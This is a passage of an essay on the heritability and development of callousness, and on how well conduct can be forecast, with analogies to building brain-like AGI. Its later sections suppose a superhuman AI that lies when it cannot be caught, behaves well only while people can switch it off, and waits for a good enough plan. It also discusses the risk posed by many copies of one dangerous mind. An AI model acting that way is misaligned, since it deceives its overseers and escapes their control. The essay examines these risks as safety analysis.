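Later estimates of the genetic contribution vary. In *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020) cite reviews with estimates from 36 to 78 per cent. In *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015) studied 5,092 pairs of sixteen-year-old twins and attributed 58 per cent of the variation to genes and, unusually, 26 per cent to the environment the twins shared. One parent filled in the questionnaire for both twins, so part of that 26 per cent could reflect how harshly the parent judges children in general.

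Highly heritable traits can still change. When Takahashi's team followed nearly 9,000 twin pairs, callousness at seven correlated only 0.31 with callousness at sixteen. The genes that influenced children's initial level of callousness were mostly different from those that influenced whether it rose or fell. Because such traits can change, Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, prefer to speak of a child's *risk* of psychopathy.

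Callousness may also have more than one cause. Clinicians distinguish callous children with little anxiety, whose condition they suspect is mainly inherited, from callous and anxious children, who more often have a history of abuse or other adversity. Tomlinson and colleagues tested this idea and found that the influence of E grew as anxiety rose in both samples. In the larger sample, the influence of genes also shrank. A machine could likewise turn out callous because its reward function contained nothing that made other people's suffering unpleasant, or because it had decent drives but learned in training that nobody can be trusted. Its builders would have to correct the reward function in the first case and the training in the second, and they might not be able to tell from the machine's conduct alone which was at fault.

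### The amygdala in callous and altruistic people

According to *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?*, psychopathic traits are especially good predictors of aggression that serves a purpose, such as an assault during a robbery. This suggests a lack of aversion to harming others more than an excess of anger. Most people find another person's fear unpleasant, which discourages them from causing it. Neuroscientists have looked for what differs in people with psychopathic traits in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that responds to frightened faces, among other things.

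Yaling Yang and colleagues (2009) scanned 27 people with psychopathy and 32 controls and found that the amygdala was 17 to 19 per cent smaller in the psychopathic group. Abigail Marsh's team (2014) compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 controls and reported that the donors' right amygdala was larger and responded more strongly to fearful faces. These results fit well with the idea of a continuum from callousness to extreme kindness.

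Groups of twenty or thirty are too small to support firm conclusions, though. A small study reaches statistical significance only if the difference in its sample happens to be large, so published differences tend to be exaggerated. Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed the brain-scanning research on psychopathy in 2022. Most of the studies had found no difference in the amygdala, and those that found one tended to be statistically weaker. Nobody appears to have repeated the donor study on a much larger group.

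Even if the difference is reliable, its cause would still be unknown, because the researchers scanned adults with decades of experience. Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, which experience shapes. If he is right, an unusual amygdala might result from unusual innate signals elsewhere in the brain or from unusual experiences. An engineer who copied the donors' larger amygdala into a machine might therefore copy a result of their kindness without copying its cause.

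### Inherited differences in what feels good

Byrnes proposes that temperament differs because people inherit somewhat different reward functions. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he uses this idea to defend holding two beliefs that many readers think incompatible: that genes predict adult personality much better than parenting does, and that people learn their goals and preferences from reward. Over a lifetime, he argues, each person tries many ways of living and keeps those that suit their own rewards, so learning carries inherited differences into adult character.

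This seems paradoxical because of two assumptions, both of which he rejects. One is that children learn habits and then get stuck with them. Accents and some phobias persist, but people keep trying new habits as they move, change jobs and fall in love, and they drop those that no longer help them. This would explain why the effects of the home fade, and why the heritability of many traits rises between infancy and adulthood. For example, a child with a taste for authoritarian ideas won't hold them until she has met somebody who does.

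Byrnes also denies that parents control a child's rewards. A mother can praise her son a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and he may not enjoy it. But if he finds defiant thoughts pleasant, his own brain can reward him thousands of times a day, always at the right moment. Byrnes admits that nobody knows what innate circuit would make defiance pleasant.

*Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), an adoption study of 561 families by Rebecca Waller and colleagues, offers some support for a link between specific drives and callousness. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, and these children were more likely to become callous, even though adoptive parents raised them. Biological mothers who took little pleasure in closeness also had children who were more callous. Fear and affection look much more like innate signals than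 callousness does. A child who hardly feels fear may learn less from a scolding and may be slower to recognise fear in others.

Some inherited differences may not involve reward. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and could become anxious even with ordinary drives. A machine without a body would have no equivalent, although people might well treat it differently depending on the face or voice its makers gave it.

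In an engineered mind, temperament would correspond mainly to the strengths of the terms in the reward function, such as how unpleasant another's distress is and how pleasant approval is, and perhaps to settings that control how fast it learns. If genes for personality work largely in combination, so may these settings. Byrnes notes that resemblance in such traits falls off very quickly with genetic distance, so a great-uncle's character is a poor guide to one's own. By the same logic, drives close to a kind person's might not produce an approximately kind machine. This is speculative, because combinations of genes differ from combinations of reward settings, but it is a reason not to assume that the effects of adjusting drives one at a time will add up.

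E, the variation that neither genes nor a shared home explains, also has a counterpart in learning systems. Even identical twins raised in the same home differ, partly because of error in the questionnaires and partly because of luck. A learning system also starts with random settings and receives its data in a particular order, so two machines with the same reward function and the same data could still diverge.

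### The quarrel over shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, published in 2022, holds that people are born with crude reward circuits and that experience builds their values on top of these. In this theory, values are many small habits of caring, or "shards", that particular situations activate. A child who tastes sweets learns to want them when they are near, and in a similar way learns to want friends, praise and eventually fairness. Pope and Turner borrowed much of the neuroscience from Byrnes, including the claim that most of the brain learns from scratch.

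Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that the theory comes too close to treating the newborn mind as a blank slate. He argued that if everybody had the same few crude rewards and experience shaped everything else, people's values should reflect their homes and cultures. But twin studies find moderate heritability for moral, political and religious values, with little influence from the environment siblings share. Under the theory, heritability should also fall with age as experience accumulates, but for many traits it rises. Miller added that brain-imaging studies find genetic influence on the wiring of the whole cortex, which, according to the theory, learns from scratch.

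Pope answered that he had never meant to deny any of this, and his rough guess was that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. His claim was about how genes can act. A learned concept such as death ends up in different neurons in different people, so the genome can't directly wire "death" to fear. It has to work through something it can locate in advance, such as a reward for a particular taste or sound. Miller thought Pope was arguing from a lack of imagination, since nobody can say how genes build a hand either. Byrnes accepted the twin evidence and explained it by inherited differences in reward and people's slow search for a life that suits them. He also pointed out that the cortex can inherit its large-scale layout and still have to learn everything it knows.

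Miller is right to doubt any theory in which all humans have the same innate drives. But his evidence doesn't refute learning from reward, because twin studies measure how much genes matter, not how they act. Under either explanation, humans don't share a single standard set of drives, so builders trying to copy "the" human reward function would have to choose between a particular person's and some average that may never have matched any real person's.

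### What parents, mentors and societies change

Parents do influence callousness, at least during childhood. The clearest evidence comes from identical twins whose parents treat them differently, since genes can't explain a difference between them. *Annual Research Review* reports that the twin who received harsher parenting tended to be more aggressive and more callous. The twin who received less warmth tended to be more callous but not more aggressive.

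Children also influence how their parents treat them. Patrizia Pezzoli and colleagues studied 9,260 pairs of twins between the ages of seven and twelve (described in Psychiatric News, 2024). They recommend supporting parents and working on the child's behaviours that may provoke a negative response. It is hard to be warm to a cold child, so the child's own coldness probably explains part of the correlation between cold homes and cold children.

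Adoption can separate the effects of parenting from those of the genes parents normally pass on. In *Heritable and nonheritable pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviors* (2016), Luke Hyde and colleagues studied the same 561 adopted children as Waller's team. They watched the adoptive mothers with their children at eighteen months and measured callous behaviour at twenty-seven months. Children were more callous if their biological mothers, who had not raised them, had a history of severe antisocial behaviour. *Parental positive regard and expressed emotion* describes the rest of the result: when adoptive mothers gave more positive reinforcement, callous behaviour declined and the inherited risk had less effect.

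This seems at first to conflict with twin studies in which the home explains almost none of the variation. The conflict may arise partly because the simplest twin calculation counts the benefit as genetic. If warmth helps mainly those children who have inherited a risk, identical twins will respond to it alike and fraternal twins often won't, so the calculation adds the effect to A, the genetic share. The effect may also be real at age two and gone by thirty, as Byrnes would expect. Among Kendler's adoptees, the influences of genes and home on criminal convictions simply added up, which gives little support to the idea that good homes particularly help children at genetic risk.

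An experiment is better evidence than either design. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) studied a German programme in which volunteers, mostly university students, spend time each week with a child of primary-school age. The researchers offered places by lottery to several hundred children from disadvantaged families. They measured trust and generosity in games and asked mothers how considerate their children were. After a year with a mentor, the children had become more prosocial than those who lost the lottery, and the difference was still there two years later. It was roughly large enough to close the gap with children from better-off homes. We don't know whether the effect lasts into adulthood, but it came from an afternoon a week with one student, which is a very small part of an upbringing.

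Conditions in a society may also shape its members' personalities. In 2025 Ingo Zettler and colleagues compared the questionnaire answers of about 1.8 million people in 183 countries with records of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence from roughly two decades earlier. People from countries with worse conditions scored higher on average for what the researchers call aversive personality, a readiness to pursue one's own interests at the expense of others. The same pattern appeared across American states. The participants were internet volunteers, who may not be representative of their societies. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because callous people may help to make a society corrupt. The result is compatible with the finding that countries explain only about an eighth of the variation in altruism, since an influence can shift a country's average slightly and leave nearly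 all the differences between its people unchanged.

### Childhoods outside the normal range

Thousands of infants spent their first months or years in Romanian state orphanages before and after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989. They were often underfed and got almost no individual attention. Michael Rutter, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania, most of them from such institutions. Those who left the institutions before the age of six months grew up much like children adopted within Britain. Many of those who stayed longer still had marked problems as young adults, including inattention and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, despite years in a good home. About a fifth of those who stayed longer showed no such problems at any age.

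Another team ran a randomised trial with 136 institutionalised children in Bucharest and placed half of them with foster families it had recruited and trained. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues (2015) measured callous-unemotional traits in these children at about age twelve. They were more callous on average than children who had never lived in an institution. Among the boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned to stay in institutions. The researchers found no such benefit for girls, and the groups were small. Still, the random assignment rules out genes as the cause of the difference between the boys.

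Such effects hardly appear in ordinary twin studies, and they are no contradiction of them. If V(G) stands for the variation due to genes and V(E) for the variation due to everything else, then

heritability = V(G) / (V(G) + V(E)).

Suppose genes and environment each contribute 50 units to the variance in children's warmth, so that heritability is 50 per cent. If upbringing then made every child in the population colder by the same large amount, the differences among the children would stay the same, and so would the heritability. Height is highly heritable, yet average height in Japan rose by three or four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War, mostly because of better food.

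In *Heritability*, Byrnes limits the rule that parenting hardly affects adult personality to practices that are reasonably common among middle-class families in rich countries. The rule doesn't cover severe neglect, new technologies, or skills that hardly any parents have. An AGI's upbringing would fall outside these limits in nearly every way. It might read millions of books before it met anyone, have no body and no playmates, and live through decades of experience in weeks. We can't use twin studies to estimate how much such a childhood would matter, because no twin has had one.

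### Why a loving family would not be enough

A child who grows kind in response to kindness does so because evolution built a mind that responds that way, as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out years ago. A machine would need the same response built in. People new to the subject often suggest simply raising the machine in a loving human family, which has some merit because affection evidently helps human children. But people have also raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with great affection, sometimes with terrible results, because the animals' own drives determined what they learned from it. Psychopathy suggests that even some human children respond only weakly to kindness.

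In a more careful version of the proposal, the computational neuroscientist David Jilk and his colleagues would first work out the human social instincts and install them, and only then raise the machine among people. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing but doubts it is practical. He estimates that a brain-like AGI might run a thousand times faster than a person and live through the equivalent of twenty years in about a week. A few thousand hours of conversation with a human family would then take far longer than the rest of its training, and a team that insisted on them could lose to a team that didn't. He suggests that the machine might learn mostly by watching videos of people, perhaps with labels marking which ones deserve admiration.

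Programmers would have one advantage over parents, because they can write the reward function and, with good enough tools for inspecting the machine's thoughts, might reward the thoughts themselves. Ordinary parents' failure to shape their children's adult characters is therefore weak evidence that programmers would fail to shape an AGI's.

Other evidence from humans is less encouraging. Byrnes argues in the same essay on heritability that parents can plant an idea a child would never otherwise encounter, such as an obscure hobby, but that nobody needs to be introduced to dishonesty, because by adulthood everyone has tried it and either found it appealing or not. A machine that kept learning after it left its foster family would also discover lying and bullying, and would continue them if its reward function reinforced them. Another reader of the essay objected that there are so many possible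 ways to live that a learner may never explore far beyond the ones it learned in childhood. That is a fair point about hobbies, and perhaps about religion, but it would be unwise to depend on it for a mind that lives through a thousand years of experience in a single year.

### Why evolution has left a callous tail

The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that natural selection has preserved a heritable tendency to callousness even though victims punish it. When cheats are rare, they do very well, because victims are plentiful and seldom on their guard. As cheats become more common, they meet more suspicious people and more of one another, and they lose their advantage. For example, if cheats have more children than honest people when they make up less than 2 per cent of the population, and fewer when they make up more, their share will settle near 2 per cent. Biologists call this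 frequency-dependent selection.

Mealey thought it explained a small group who are callous by inheritance, almost regardless of their upbringing. She described a larger group with less extreme temperaments, who take up cheating when poverty, neglect or failure in honest competition makes it their best option. Her division resembles the one clinicians now draw between callous children without anxiety and those with it. The twin evidence on anxiety gives her division modest support.

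The rival explanation is that callousness is a malfunction with no benefit, caused by mutation load. Every generation produces new harmful mutations, and selection takes time to remove them. In the simplest case, a variant that arises at a rate *u* per generation and reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction *s* settles at a frequency of about *u/s*. If *u* is one in 100,000 and *s* is 1 per cent, about one in a thousand copies of the gene will carry the variant. Thousands of genes affect the brain, so everyone has some harmful variants, and an unlucky few might have a combination that damages their capacity for sympathy.

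The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Martin Lalumière, Grant Harris and Marnie Rice (2001) reasoned that if psychopathy were a malfunction, psychopaths should show other signs of disturbed development, such as difficult births and lopsided bodies. Psychopathic offenders showed fewer of these signs than other offenders, which favours Mealey's view. But Karin Verweij and colleagues (2012) found that common genetic variants explain less than a tenth of the variation in personality, as one would expect if rare and mostly harmful mutations caused much of it. Genes that act in combination would produce the same result, so this finding is ambiguous.

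Neither process would operate on a designed mind. An AGI has no ancestors who benefited from cheating when 2 per cent of the population cheated, and it inherits no mutations. The share of callous people among humans therefore does not determine how common callousness would be among AGIs. Builders who understood the relevant drives could in principle leave it out, but they could also include it by mistake, at any frequency. Evolution has tested each human drive over many generations and discarded the most ruinous versions, while a first attempt at a reward function will not have been tested in this way.

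If Mealey is right about her larger group, ordinary human drives include the capacity to become callous when honesty stops being advantageous, and most people never show it because their circumstances give them no reason to. A machine with a faithful copy of a normal person's drives would also have that capacity, and it would be in unusual circumstances.

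## How well one person's conduct can be predicted

Most people predict what someone will do from that person's past conduct, without any theory of drives or upbringing. For about a century, researchers have tested how well this works. The accuracy depends on whether the forecast is about a habit or a single act, and on how much the person's situation changes in the meantime.

### Single acts and long averages

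Walter Mischel, an American psychologist, argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that personality tests predict behaviour poorly. The correlation between a person's score on a trait and their behaviour in a particular situation seldom exceeded 0.3, so a trait usually accounted for no more than 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in behaviour. Later reviewers thought 0.4 was a fairer upper limit, which raises the share to 16 per cent. Mischel drew on a study from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was dishonest in one test was only somewhat more likely than the others to be dishonest in the next.

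Situations don't predict single acts much better than character does, although some psychologists concluded that situations decide what people do and that character hardly matters. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer took famous experiments on the influence of situations, including Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, and converted the results into correlations, which were also roughly 0.4.

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that a single act is like a single exam question, which even a good student may get wrong. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but averages over many days agreed closely. A standard formula explains the improvement. If any two single acts have a correlation of r, the average of k acts and the average of k other acts have a correlation of

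R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Suppose the correlation between two single acts, r, is 0.2, so that one act accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in another. The correlation between the averages of two sets of acts is then 0.71 for sets of ten and 0.88 for sets of thirty, so the average of thirty acts accounts for 78 per cent of the variation in the average of the next thirty.

Epstein's reply shows that character is real, but averaging mainly helps to forecast other averages. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a person's record and her next single act can't exceed the square root of r, however long the record is. If r is 0.2, the limit is about 0.45, which means the record explains at most 20 per cent of the variation in single acts. The shopkeeper can be fairly sure what share of bills her neighbour will pay over the next ten years and still be wrong about whether he will pay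 this month's. For a mind that could do enormous harm with one decision, the important forecast is of the single act. A machine might be more consistent than a person, which would raise both r and the limit, but its builders couldn't assume this beforehand.

The formula also assumes that past and future acts come from the same mix of situations. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later studied children at a summer camp and found stable patterns of behaviour that depended on the situation. One boy might regularly lash out when other children teased him but not when adults scolded him, while another did the reverse. A counsellor who had watched a boy for weeks, but only with adults, could still misjudge how he would treat other children.

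### Forecasting a child's life

Life outcomes are harder to predict than habits. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that social scientists and computer scientists ran in 2017. The data covered 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children and visited their homes, which produced 12,942 variables per family by the time the child was nine. Competitors also saw how half of the families were doing when the child was fifteen, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

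The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's perseverance or "grit", the household's material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted, the main caregiver had lost a job or the caregiver had taken part in job training. The organisers scored each model by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from guessing the average)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 if its predictions are perfect. Of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries, many used elaborate machine learning. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for everything else, including grit, the outcome closest to a character trait.

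The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It was only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All the teams tended to predict badly for the same children, often those with unusually high or low grades, and for the families that were evicted. The models were therefore least useful for the rare cases, which are the ones that someone worried about a cruel mind would want to identify.

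These forecasts were about known individuals, but they mostly predicted circumstances. Landlords and employers also affected the outcomes, so a low score for predicting eviction doesn't show that character is unpredictable. Princeton SPIA (2020) quotes Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, who thought that either luck matters a great deal or social scientists' theories lack important variables.

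To find out which, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, many of whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. They divide the expected error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here X is everything recorded about a child, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right is how much outcomes vary among children with identical records, and only better records can reduce it. The second is the model's error in estimating the average outcome for such children.

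The interviews revealed several causes of the first kind of error. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a happy and stable childhood until her father died, some time after the last measurement at age nine. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy did badly in the one term that counted because he was attending online classes from the basement, where he played video games. Another girl had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. But the two fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

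The builders of a brain-like AGI could keep much better records, because they could log everything that happened to the machine. But the second kind of error would be much worse, because the first team to build such a machine could learn only from its own prototypes. The competitors had data on 2,121 children from which to learn what usually follows from a given childhood, and even that was too few for so many variables.

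The limits on prediction found in the Challenge are not permanent, either. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study of essays by Britons born in 1958, reports that a language model could predict ability and schooling about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Its authors caution that predicting these outcomes doesn't explain what links them to the essays.

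### Simulating people with language models

The best recent forecasts of individuals also come from language models. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. In the revised version of the study, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, then asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

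On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about politics, religion, family and similar topics, the simulations matched the person's actual answer 72.8 per cent of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time.

An earlier version of the study by Park and colleagues reported that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own second attempt, a figure that other researchers often repeat, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) does. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a similar 87 per cent for simulations, or "digital twins", of more than 2,000 people. Such percentages are less impressive than they sound, because in the study by Park and colleagues, always guessing the most common answer, without knowing anything about the participant, would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, which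 is already 75 per cent of the participants' own consistency. A fairer summary is that the simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the participants' second attempt.

A program can have a low average error and still be unable to tell people apart. If everyone answers 5, 6 or 7 on a seven-point question, a program that always guesses 6 is never off by more than a sixth of the scale. For this reason *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared digital twins with the people they were modelled on in 19 studies, measured correlation across people as well as average error.

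The simulations also predicted personality well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual trait scores. But those scores come from a questionnaire, so the simulations were again predicting how people describe themselves. The games, which included the dictator game, the public goods game and a trust game, tested decisions about money. With choices on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, while the participants' second attempts differed from their first by 0.21.

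Two hours of interview and many survey answers predicted a person's conduct towards strangers no better than knowing how the average person behaves. The simulated players also stayed too close to the choice that earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. An AGI's builders would face the same difficulty if they relied on what the machine told them about its values.

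Centaur is a model that predicts people's choices instead of their opinions. Marcel Binz and his colleagues published it in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), and a preprint by Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur* (2024), explains the method. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data. For each of these participants, Centaur received a transcript of the person's choices so far and assigned a probability to every option in the next choice.

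Centaur's average error score was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had written for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, while the older models gave about 57 per cent. Centaur also did better when the researchers changed the story around an experiment or added a third option. These were predictions about individuals, but Centaur had been given each person's immediately preceding choices in the same task.

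Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person throughout a task. In one of their tests, a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After fifty rounds the odds swap without warning, and people notice after several rounds and switch machines. A crude model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right about most of a person's choices but wrong when they switch, and if it plays by itself it will never switch. When Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the losing machine to the end.

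The two teams disagree about another task, which tests how much people explore when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it missed the effect of having more rounds. Other critics object that good predictions don't make Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. For anyone forecasting conduct in new conditions, the slot machines are a more worrying problem than this objection, because forecasts based on habit can be very accurate until incentives change.

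### What power does to conduct

A large gain in power greatly changes a person's incentives. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave Swiss business students different amounts of power and watched how they used it.

The first experiment had 478 participants, of whom 162 were randomly chosen as leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and made one decision about how to pay themselves and their followers, who had no say. A leader could accept a default that paid the leader slightly more, give up a little to make the payments equal, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders also had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points while the followers lost 180.

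| Leader's position | Estimated chance of an antisocial choice |
|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% |

In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3 per cent chose an antisocial option, and the researchers announced this result to the whole group. The 168 students who became leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. Of these leaders, 72 chosen at random received two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47 per cent of those with little power never took it in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent (13 of 67) of those with more power. More than half of the group with more power took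 an antisocial option at least half the time.

The leaders earned $59 on average, so the stakes were higher than in most such games. But the experiment changed more than power. When a leader with three followers took the 50 points, each follower lost 20 instead of one person losing 60, which may have felt less cruel. The fourth option also tripled the reward for selfishness. We therefore can't tell how much of the change came from power itself and how much came from a larger reward and harm spread over more people. Real power usually brings both of these, so the combination is realistic.

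The students had also taken a personality test that included honesty, the trait that most consistently set apart the kidney donors and other altruists studied by Rhoads and colleagues. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected leaders from the effect of more power. With 168 leaders, they could have missed a modest protective effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who behave well under ordinary conditions will keep doing so when conditions change.

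They did find that power had more effect on leaders with high testosterone. That finding warrants caution because *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found no link between testosterone and choices in the dictator or public goods games. This study did not vary power, so it doesn't directly refute the earlier result.

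Later studies disagree about why powerful people misbehave. *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, a University of Melbourne summary of an experiment with 206 people, argues that power changes people. The researchers told each participant that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them "boss" of a group task. *Cheating at the Top* puts more weight on who gets power. In its studies, a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than power did. It predicts that power and dishonesty will go together most where people compete for power, and less where they take turns.

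The main difficulty with learning from historical rulers is that they aren't a random sample of people. Most of them wanted power badly, and many had to defeat ruthless rivals to get it, so a cruel dictator may have been cruel long before he took office. Hereditary monarchs come closer to a random sample, since they didn't have to seek the throne, but few of them had an ordinary upbringing. Rulers also depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, so even the conduct of mild rulers doesn't show what people do when nobody can stop them. History gives good evidence that some people treat their subjects terribly, but we can't use it to estimate what proportion of ordinary people would do so.

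### Whether good conduct needs a chance of being caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers this problem for an AI far more capable than people, with a drive that makes it feel good when someone it admires thinks well of it. He calls this drive Approval Reward in humans and believes it underlies pride, honesty and respect for norms. He was long undecided about whether those virtues would survive an extreme imbalance of power, and he presents the case as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist.

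The pessimist starts with Byrnes's own honesty, which Byrnes thinks is stricter than average. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, but only because being caught is at least slightly plausible. A superhuman AI could think of lies that nobody would ever discover, so nothing would hold it back. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people's behavior often deteriorates when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. An AI that simply wanted admiration could also get it by brainwashing people.

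The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who can't catch them. For example, they may try to live up to a cartoon character or to Jesus, and they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he is right, even though they may think less of him for it. The optimist concludes that Byrnes fears failing to be an honest person, and that he feels this fear in private too. But the optimist agrees that an AI that was merely afraid of being caught would be dangerous, because it would wait until it had a good enough plan.

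On absolute power, the optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that if humans need an occasional risk of exposure to stay honest, engineers might discover why and adjust the mechanism in a machine. The pessimist doubts this and suspects that the need has deep causes. Byrnes concludes that some virtuous motives withstand extreme imbalances of power, but arise only in a certain kind of set-up.

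His conclusion is reasonable, though two of the optimist's examples are weak. One is a believer who thinks Jesus sees everything, and who therefore expects to be caught. The other is Lee, whose government held political opponents without trial, one of them for more than twenty years, so he is a doubtful example of how a powerful man treats people who can't resist him. The argument from introspection is better, but it comes from one unusually scrupulous man and can't show how common his kind of honesty is.

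Experiments suggest that only some generosity depends on an audience. Gifts in the dictator game shrink when even the experimenter can't see who gave what, but they don't disappear. In the experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, every leader was anonymous, however much power they had, so a lower risk of exposure can't explain why the powerful ones behaved worse. Fear of exposure is also unlikely to explain the restraint of the 13 who never gave in, a minority of the leaders with the most to gain. Some people therefore keep to a norm even when breaking it would be safe and profitable, at least for modest sums.

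A forecaster would need to know which motive a particular mind has, and may not be able to infer it from past conduct. Someone who is honest from pride and someone who is honest from fear will behave alike as long as lying is risky. Epstein's averages don't help here, because a thousand honest acts under observation are excellent evidence about the next thousand observed acts but much weaker evidence about the first unobserved one.

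### Which forecasts are safe

Some predictions about people hold whatever their motives. Nearly everyone wants food, safety, company and some respect, and nearly everyone understands what a promise, a theft or an insult is. Knowing what people have in common makes many predictions possible, as the success of guessing the most common survey answer shows. Some of this would apply to a brain-like AGI. It would need human concepts to deal with people, so its builders could safely expect it to understand fairness and to know when someone would object to being cheated. They could safely predict its needs only to the extent that they had copied the human drives. For example, it would not want food if it had no hunger drive, but it would almost certainly look for approval if it found approval rewarding.

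How someone treats people who can't reward or punish them is much harder to predict. Long interviews didn't help to predict choices in the dictator game and similar games. A test of honesty predicted how leaders behaved at first, but not how their behaviour changed as their power grew. A person who is considerate to colleagues, customers and the police may not be considerate to a prisoner. If a brain-like AGI became much more powerful than the people around it, they would all be in the prisoner's position. Its good behaviour while people could still switch it off would be a poor guide to how it would treat them after that.

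## The arithmetic of one mind, copied and selected

If nobody can reliably forecast how a particular mind will treat people who have no power over it, its builders must rely on probabilities. Those probabilities change when they copy one mind many times, and again when they choose which mind to copy. The examples below assume that one mind in a hundred is dangerous, meaning that it would do serious harm if it had the power and saw some advantage in it. This figure is only illustrative, though it is roughly the rate of clinical-level psychopathy among adults. Nobody knows the right figure for an engineered mind, or whether such a mind would be a draw from humanity at all.

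### A thousand minds, or one mind a thousand times

A company that wants a thousand AGI workers could train a thousand minds separately, or train one and copy it. Copying software costs almost nothing, so the company would probably copy.

If the company trained N minds independently, each with a probability p of being dangerous, and the character of one gave no clue to the others, the number of dangerous minds would average Np, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)). For a thousand minds and a probability of 1 per cent, the average would be 10 and the standard deviation about 3. The actual number would almost always lie between 1 and 20, and the other 980 or more could watch the dangerous ones, report them and if necessary overpower them, much as human societies do with their own callous minority.

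A thousand copies of one mind are either all safe or all dangerous.

| | 1,000 independent minds | 1,000 copies of one mind |
|---|---|---|
| Average number dangerous | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance that none is dangerous | about 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance that more than half are | practically zero | 1% |

The averages match because each mind adds 0.01 to the expected number of dangerous minds, however it is related to the others. But harm can grow faster than the number of dangerous minds. Ten dishonest employees in a bank of a thousand will steal some money, but if all thousand are dishonest, including the auditors, they will empty the bank. If harm grew with the square of the dangerous share, copying would make the average harm about ninety times greater.

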